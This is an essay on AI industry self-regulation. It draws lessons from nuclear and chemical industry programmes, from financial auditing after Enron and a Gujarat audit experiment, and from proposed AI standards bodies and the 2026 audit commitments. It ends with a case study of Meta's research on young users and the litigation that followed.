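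Operators can also have a financial reason to delay safety checks. In late 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the owner persuaded it to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost around $600 million. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

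The incentive suggested by Hausman's result is weaker for AI developers. A model that could help someone build a weapon still works, so the developer can keep selling it until somebody misuses it.

### A chemical programme without inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten guiding principles and follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accidents. The members had the same kind of motive as the reactor operators, since a disaster at one company had damaged all their reputations. But they assessed their own progress, no outsider checked it, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

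*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic emissions to compare members' plants with similar plants of non-members. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and members then cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. This suggests that membership told the public little about a company's conduct. It doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because those that expected to improve slowly may have had the most to gain from a good label.

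Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both published in 2013, had more mixed results. One estimated that the programme raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16%, and the other that it reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants each year. An explosion damages the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas most people never hear about routine emissions. Companies may not need inspectors to make them prevent failures that visibly hurt them. In the mid-2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors.

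### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share good practices and support industry standards, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance, funds research and helps companies exchange information about threats, but it doesn't inspect or grade its members. In November 2026 it proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

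In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer inspection when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results. But the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch. Neither company saw how the other made its decisions.

A standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would go further. He called for it in July 2026 and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds to police American brokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the reviews could later become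 a condition of selling a model. It also describes rival plans from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wanted an American-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They went ahead without it, hoping to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced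 a launch by early December 2026.

The body would set standards for testing before release, for reporting incidents and for certifying outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself, according to a Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

Its enforcement powers are also undecided, and they matter more than its resemblance to FINRA. American law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel members under a federal agency's supervision. Expulsion ends a broker's business, whereas a developer that left a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology wants any system of outside testing to include a duty to fix the problems testers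 find. Without inspections and penalties, the new body would look more like early Responsible Care than INPO.

Developers have also continued to sign pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten principles for responsible development.

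### Do AI developers share one another's fate?

When INPO began, most electricity companies had local monopolies. A company in Ohio gained no customers when a plant in Pennsylvania closed, so an accident elsewhere could only hurt it. An AI developer can gain from a rival's failure, because the rival's customers need another model.

Suppose one AI company has a serious failure. The government then either restricts every developer, which costs a rival $10 billion, or does nothing, in which case the rival wins $3 billion of new business. The rival has a financial reason to help prevent the failure only if the chance of restrictions is above about 23%. At 20%, it comes out $400 million ahead on average. A reactor operator that gains nothing from another operator's accident would want to prevent it however small the chance of restrictions was.

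Whether one developer's failure harms the others surely depends on the kind of failure. If a model invents figures in a bank's report, the bank may switch to a competitor, and few people will call for new laws. If a model helps someone carry out a deadly attack, governments may well restrict all similar models. So a failure is probably most likely to harm other developers when it hurts outsiders, which is also where customers give developers the least reason to be careful. That makes a joint body more promising for testing dangerous abilities than for testing ordinary reliability. But reactor operators founded INPO after an accident had shown them what they could lose, while AI developers would have to act on a forecast.

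Inspection is also riskier for AI developers than for nuclear operators. An engineer visiting another company's reactor can learn little that would help win its customers, while an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn a lot about building a better model. Rubio-Licht describes Elon Musk's suggestion that rivals test one another's models before release, which would avoid part of this problem. Rivals would look hard for faults because they gain if a launch is delayed. They might exaggerate their findings for the same reason, so a neutral body would have to check the results.

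### Competition law and companies that stay out

Rival companies that agree on how to behave may break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this legal risk may deter American developers from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good. Sharing a test method is probably fairly safe, but agreeing to hold back strong models until they pass a test is riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

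Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1988 it ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped to pack a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller AI companies have a similar worry about rules shaped by a few large developers. Courts have been more lenient towards financial self-regulators whose rules a federal agency supervises, so the planned AI body may have lost legal protection as well as power when it lost government oversight.

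The companies that most need inspecting may also refuse to join. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to take part in the first round of assessments, 李 reports, though the standards could cover their models if those became capable enough. Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and xAI accepted only its safety chapter, according to thezvi in *The Week in AI Governance*. Musk wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part in his testing scheme, but an American body has little power over them. If a company outside the scheme caused a disaster, members could face the same restrictions as that company, however well they had inspected one another.

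## Financial auditing and the AI audit commitments of 2026

A company that doesn't want rivals to inspect it can hire an outside firm instead. Listed companies have long hired auditors to check their accounts, and in September 2026 six AI companies promised to do something similar with their safety work. The obvious weakness is that the company usually chooses and pays its examiner, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model.

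### The three lines

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". At a bank, the first line is the traders and loan officers, who are responsible for managing the risks they take. The second line is the risk and compliance departments, which set limits, give advice and challenge the traders. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the business, reports to the board of directors, and checks whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

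Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. A chief risk officer gives the directors an estimate of how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust it.

In 2002 Cynthia Cooper and her team of internal auditors discovered that their employer, the telephone company WorldCom, had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which made its profits look much larger. The finance chief asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she went to the board's audit committee instead. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

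An internal auditor at an AI developer would check whether the team that tests models for dangerous abilities had run the right tests and reported the results accurately. The testing team is not itself internal audit, even if it is separate from the team that trains the models.

### What Congress changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen also audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it controlled. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose from a quarrel with Enron's managers. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy.

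Under the Act, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every quarterly and annual report and confirm that they have evaluated the company's controls. These are safeguards against error or fraud, such as a rule that the person who orders goods can't also approve the payment. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Managers must assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor also tests them and publishes an opinion.

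The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, sets the fee and receives the findings. The Act also bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine or ban them. A compulsory fee pays for the PCAOB's work.

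### Whether it worked, and what it cost

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that managers increasingly manipulated accounting estimates until 2002 and did so less afterwards. Instead, they turned more to other ways of reaching profit targets, such as cutting research or offering end-of-quarter discounts. An auditor has little reason to object to these methods, because the accounts describe them correctly. An AI developer could respond similarly to a fixed set of audited tests, by improving its model's scores on those tests while doing little about the underlying danger.

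Small listed companies must assess their own controls but don't need an outside auditor to test them. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that this exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some exempt companies had weak controls that they didn't disclose. By the same study's estimates, these companies lost $719 million in earnings because they left the weaknesses unrepaired, and their combined market value was $935 million too high because investors didn't know about the weaknesses. These estimates are rough because they depend on a statistical prediction of which companies had hidden weaknesses, but they suggest that outside testing finds problems that self-assessment misses or leaves out.

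Inspecting the auditors probably helps too. Some foreign governments used to stop the PCAOB from inspecting audit firms in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016) compared those firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect, and found that the firms open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive.

The costs were much higher than regulators had expected. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the yearly assessment of controls would cost a company about $91,000, excluding the auditor's fee. A later SEC survey found that the average total cost, including the auditor's fee, was $2.87 million before regulators simplified the rules in 2007 and $2.33 million afterward. Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rules applied, and found that the rules led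 companies to report profits more conservatively but reduced the market value of the small companies that had to comply. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that it was still unclear whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs.

A bill of $2 million or $3 million a year would hardly matter to a frontier developer, and neither would one fifty times larger. As in the invented example, the main expense would be any delay to a release.

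In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the overall rate is probably lower because the PCAOB deliberately picks riskier audits. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after its staff obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB was about to inspect and improved some of the paperwork in advance. Inspections are much less useful if auditors know which audits will be inspected.

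### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley changed many things at once for all large listed companies, so it can't be used to measure how much harm the auditee-pays model does. The best test comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, and the going rate was lower than the estimated cost of measuring emissions properly.

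*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new scheme and left the rest under the old one. Under the new scheme, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. For comparison, the researchers also had readings re-checked at plants under the old scheme.

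Under the old scheme, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while re-checks showed that 59% did. Clean reports therefore gave the regulator almost no information. Of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report but only 41 were within the limit, so a plant with a clean report had about a 44% chance of being within it, compared with 41% for plants overall.

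Auditors under the new scheme were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. If false reports about particulates fell by the same proportion, and the plants polluted as before, a clean report would have been right about 80% of the time. Auditors who worked under both schemes at once were more honest at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the old scheme's problem wasn't mainly that it attracted dishonest people.

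The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it could see their true readings. In 2015 Gujarat began requiring that auditors be assigned at random.

A calculation shows why the change in payment could have such a large effect. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for eight more years. If a damning report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, the report costs the auditor an average of $8 million in lost income. If inspectors re-check one audit in ten, the penalty for a false report must exceed $80 million to outweigh that loss. When somebody else assigns the auditor and sets the fee, a damning report costs the auditor nothing, so a small penalty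 is enough.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and re-checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Gujarat also had a fixed legal limit, a standard way to measure soot and many auditors to choose from. AI has few qualified auditors, which makes random assignment hard, but central payment would work even with a handful. Re-checking may be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep a copy of a model and let a second team repeat the test on the same system, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day.

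### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett wants frontier developers to set up internal audit, as banks do. The people who build a model often also test it, and because they want to release it, they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. An internal auditor could join the discussion of results, ask why the company had skipped a test that other developers run, and hire people to test its security by attacking it. The auditor could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pause if their precautions were inadequate for a model's abilities. Schuett argues that because a pause would be extremely costly, the staff involved have strong incentives to conclude that the precautions are good enough.

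An internal auditor would also give the board a source of information other than the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and he soon returned. Schuett doesn't claim internal audit would have changed the outcome. An internal auditor could also receive complaints from employees who don't trust their managers but don't want to make dangerous information public.

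An internal audit unit might have helped at Boeing, where apparently nobody put together the separate warnings about the 737 MAX. But internal audit doesn't change how much of the harm a company pays for, so a well-informed board that answers to shareholders could still decide that a test or a delay costs too much.

Schuett accepts that internal audit has other limits. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, and an internal auditor who found flaws in the methods might have added weeks or months to that. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, so a company needs outside checks too.

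*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine. The first is the model itself, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it behaves. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways past the safeguards. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft. These change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills. The third, and the cheapest to audit, is how the company makes decisions, including who can stop a release and who can overrule them. This option also interferes least with the technical work, so a company that mainly wanted to look responsible would have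 reason to choose it.

The company must also decide who does the auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees can see the most sensitive material with less risk of a leak, while outsiders are more independent. How often to audit is harder to settle. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model would miss most releases, although a yearly audit might be enough for the company's decision-making rules. Auditors also need different kinds of access, from policy documents and staff interviews to logs and code. The company could reduce the risk of leaks by letting them read the most secret material only in a secure room or for a limited time.

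No frontier developer seems to have announced an internal audit unit for AI safety. Schuett found no public sign of internal audit at these companies, and in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies whose internal auditors check their accounts and ordinary controls, but those auditors don't necessarily examine safety tests. Anthropic has a team that looks for flaws in its methods for making models behave well, and OpenAI's board has a safety committee. The team does technical research and the committee receives reports, so neither does the work of an internal auditor. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but doesn't explicitly require that function to cover AI safety.

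### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, after meeting President Trump at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the commitment's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. A company must first have controls that track what its models can do and how they behave, and that stop them from breaking into computer systems. It must also give the staff who monitor this enough authority. An outside auditor then assesses the company, and an independent board committee reviews reports on its progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

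This is close to the structure of Sarbanes-Oxley, but it lacks the parts that make companies comply. No executive risks prison for a false statement about safety controls, no public body inspects the auditors, and a company can withdraw. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the four steps has one company inspect another.

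The agreement originally had no deadlines. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the six companies (with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it had bought) agreed on deadlines with the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

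So far the six companies have mostly agreed to the same dates, and none appears to have named an auditor under the agreement. Anthropic had already let METR, an outside evaluation group, review part of its risk report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning the standards body that would certify auditors.

Under these deadlines, companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, and the body that would certify auditors doesn't exist yet. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote, but the first AI auditors may have to check a company against standards it has just written for itself. Stan notes that the AI auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company's new internal team monitors models and answers to managers, it belongs to the second line, so the company could meet the deadline and still have no internal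 audit.

### For and against self-policing

Supporters can point out that the agreement exists, while Congress has passed no comparable law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical change had made earlier legislative plans obsolete, and Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open.

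Even an unenforced promise can change a company's incentives. Once an auditor has told a board committee about a weakness, the directors can't easily claim in a later lawsuit that they didn't know. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one might also face a charge of deceiving the public. Both effects depend on the auditor finding something and putting it in writing, so the company has a reason to choose an auditor who won't do that.

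Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The record of earlier promises supports some of this scepticism. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to have employees and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Judging by what they later made public, they kept the commitments unevenly and did especially badly at protecting their models from theft.

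On the day the companies signed the 2026 agreement, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before one of that summer's testing incidents. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had already noticed the problem, and another monitoring team would help only if it could stop the work.

### How much an audit can prove

The agreement requires an external auditor but doesn't specify how deeply the auditor must look. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), indicating how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they would take still less on trust, and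 at AAL-4 they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of attempts at misuse. An AAL-1 auditor might study the developer's test report and try some attacks on the product. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the monitoring staff and check their records for attacks that the report left out. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be sure that the developer had not altered the records or hidden a second system.

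The proposal also deals with auditors' incentives. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a developer. They would also choose their own measures of success. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The standard contracts and inspections resemble Sarbanes-Oxley more than Gujarat, because developers would still choose their auditors.

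### Who should choose the verifier

Several legislators want the government to set safety outcomes and license private, independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to a version by Dean Ball that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters of the idea argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, while competing verifiers can keep improving their standards.

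The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot scheme that allows up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

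AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these plans. Strict verifiers could then lose business to lenient ones. A legal shield makes this worse. In the invented example, the company expects to pay $40 million if it releases its model untested, so a certificate that removed this liability would be worth up to $40 million to it, even if the verifier had found nothing and the model were no safer. The government could take away a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to notice the leniency, which would probably require re-checks like those in Gujarat.

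AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would still choose their insurers, but an insurer that overlooked a danger could lose its own money, which gives it a stronger incentive than a verifier that risks only its reputation. That incentive is weaker for harms that can't be traced to their source and for disasters whose losses exceed the insurer's limit. For those dangers, a government could copy the Gujarat scheme more closely by charging developers a fee, assigning the verifiers itself and paying a second team to repeat some tests without warning.

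## Meta's research on young users: findings that became evidence

An auditor can check the research a company has done, but has much less to work with if the company avoided doing any. Lawsuits can give a company a reason to avoid research, because the findings may become evidence against it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented recent example. Its researchers studied how its products affected teenagers, and a former employee leaked some of their work in 2021. Five years later, Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion.

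### The leaked studies

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before leaving Meta, then called Facebook. The most quoted line came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

The researchers had given people a list of 12 problems, such as loneliness and poor body image. They asked those who had a problem whether Instagram made it better or worse or had no effect. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), objected that the figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram helped and 45.5% said it made no difference. For the other 11 problems, more girls said it helped than said it hurt.

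Another study from 2019 combined interviews and focus groups of 40 teenagers with a survey of about 2,600 in the United States and Britain. One slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. In notes it later published on the slides, Facebook pointed out that this finding came from the 40 teenagers, whom the researchers had recruited because they were struggling. The interviewers had also asked them how social media could make someone's mental health worse. Another slide reported that, among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons had thoughts that started on Instagram. Facebook said the calculation left out many relevant respondents, and that only 16 people, about 1% of everyone surveyed, had reported such thoughts starting there.

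Facebook was right that these studies could not show what Instagram causes, because they recorded what users believed and included nobody who didn't use Instagram. But the same weakness applies to the answers Facebook liked, so the survey can't show that Instagram eased loneliness either.

### The study that Meta stopped

Meta had started an experiment, Project Mercury, that could have tested for an effect. It began in 2019, according to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*. Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

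School districts suing Meta allege that the company stopped the research because it disliked the result. They say Meta told staff that negative media coverage had influenced the participants, although one employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. According to MTV Lebanon, the districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

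Meta agrees that it stopped the study but says the method was flawed. People who expect a week without Facebook to make them happier may report feeling happier whatever its real effect. Meta's spokesman, quoted by Legal Reader, said the study was a pilot meant to overcome this problem, and that Meta stopped it because it failed.

This objection is reasonable, since nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it. But Allcott and colleagues (2020), economists outside Meta, faced the same problem and still published their results. They paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment that Meta ran with academics during the 2020 election found an even smaller improvement. Project Mercury's result was therefore believable and not especially alarming, and Meta might have lost little by publishing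 it along with the company's doubts.

### What former employees told the Senate

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They had studied the safety of Meta's virtual-reality headsets, and both said Meta had tightened its control of research after Haugen's leak.

In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn said Meta's lawyers had to approve research plans, data and reports on sensitive subjects. In one of his surveys, 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness (39% of users) to physical sexual advances (14%). He said Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from the research because it considered the answers too risky to have. He also said Meta told him to erase evidence that children in Germany had received sexual demands while using the headsets.

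In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage said that Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were suffering and that it avoided collecting data on how many were underage. American privacy law restricts what a company may do with data from users it knows are under 13. Savage argued that acknowledging these children would have forced Meta to remove them, reducing the number of users it reported to shareholders.

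Meta's spokeswoman called the allegations "a few examples stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. She said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual-reality division since early 2022. Meta also said it had introduced new research rules in 2023 to ensure accuracy, according to TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*. Sattizahn (2025) replied in writing that the former employees had never alleged a "blanket" ban. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a count of approved studies doesn't show which questions lawyers removed from them.

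### Four documents and two courts

Internal messages from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, support part of this account. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Judge Yvonne Williams described researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers. The lawyers advised removing parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, and blocking or redesigning other research because of the lawsuits.

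Courts normally can't make a company reveal what its lawyers advised. Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta had lost this protection because the advice had probably furthered misconduct. She stressed that she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta committed misconduct.

A federal court in California examined the same four documents and disagreed, according to Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026). In one instance, the researchers ultimately did not change the wording. They did change a set of slides, but Meta had kept the earlier versions, so it had not destroyed evidence. The court ordered Meta to hand over those versions but let it keep the lawyers' advice secret. In July 2026, the D.C. appeals court declined to overturn Williams's ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

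The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes a Los Angeles judge's ruling that lawyers' advice on the direction of future research stays confidential so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, a lawyer can advise a researcher not to start a study but can't tell them to shred one. The two business groups call advice about risky documents routine, and cite an article for company lawyers titled "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell".

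### The trial and the settlement

In 2023, 29 states jointly sued Meta in federal court. They accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive, misleading the public about the risks and collecting children's data illegally. The investigation behind the suit followed the 2021 newspaper reports, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

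In June 2026, the judge refused Meta's request to decide the case in its favour without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied heavily on Meta's own documents. A 2019 presentation described addiction as "common on IG". Staff emailed research on problematic use to Mark Zuckerberg that year, and he agreed under questioning that Meta knew it was a real issue for a meaningful share of users. The states contrasted this with public statements, such as Instagram head Adam Mosseri's 2021 testimony to Congress that he didn't believe research suggested its products were addictive. Meta answered that social media addiction is not an established diagnosis, and that the opinions of some employees don't prove what its executives knew. The judge left those disputes to a jury.

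The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that internal studies had found that harmful experiences were much more common among young users than Meta admitted publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Mosseri began his testimony on 25 August, and the two sides announced a settlement the next day. The judge approved it almost immediately (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta denied wrongdoing, and no jury decided whether the states' claims were true.

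Meta will pay over ten years, and the final sum depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube also accept penalties (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). The maximum averages $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The case could have cost Meta as much as $1.4 trillion (Cobb, 2026, *Meta Settles Landmark Child Safety Case for Up to $17 Billion*), although a penalty that large was unlikely. Meta must also limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, which may cost it more in lost advertising revenue than the payments. It must hire an independent auditor who can report concerns to the states.

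### Why a lawyer may advise against asking

What Meta knew mattered to the states' case, and a company's own research is some of the best evidence of that. Meta argued that the laws of 13 states require some form of knowledge, and Colorado's civil penalties apply only to a company that acted knowingly or recklessly.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a popular feature harms teenagers. Removing the feature would cost it $900 million in advertising. If the feature is harmful and stays, the company expects to pay $400 million in damages if it never studied the question, or $1 billion if a written study shows that it knew. Without a study, its expected cost is $120 million. With a study, it would remove the feature after a bad result, because that costs less than the damages, so its expected cost is $270 million. The study therefore leaves the company $150 million worse off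 on average, before counting the cost of the research. Higher damages for known harms give the company a reason to remove a harmful feature, but they also discourage it from finding out whether the feature is harmful.

The law professor Wendy Wagner described a related problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a toxic product must prove that it caused their illness, which takes expensive scientific research. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, but if it doesn't, most lawsuits will fail for lack of evidence. A company can therefore be safer from lawsuits if it doesn't test. Wagner proposed that when a manufacturer has skipped basic testing, courts should presume that its product caused the harm unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

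Tobacco companies had behaved largely in line with this argument. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory that studied the effects of smoke on animals and dismissed its scientists. In 1984 Philip Morris closed a laboratory where rats had pressed levers to get nicotine. Industry lawyers feared that such findings would help smokers who sued, and for about four decades cigarette makers paid those smokers almost nothing.

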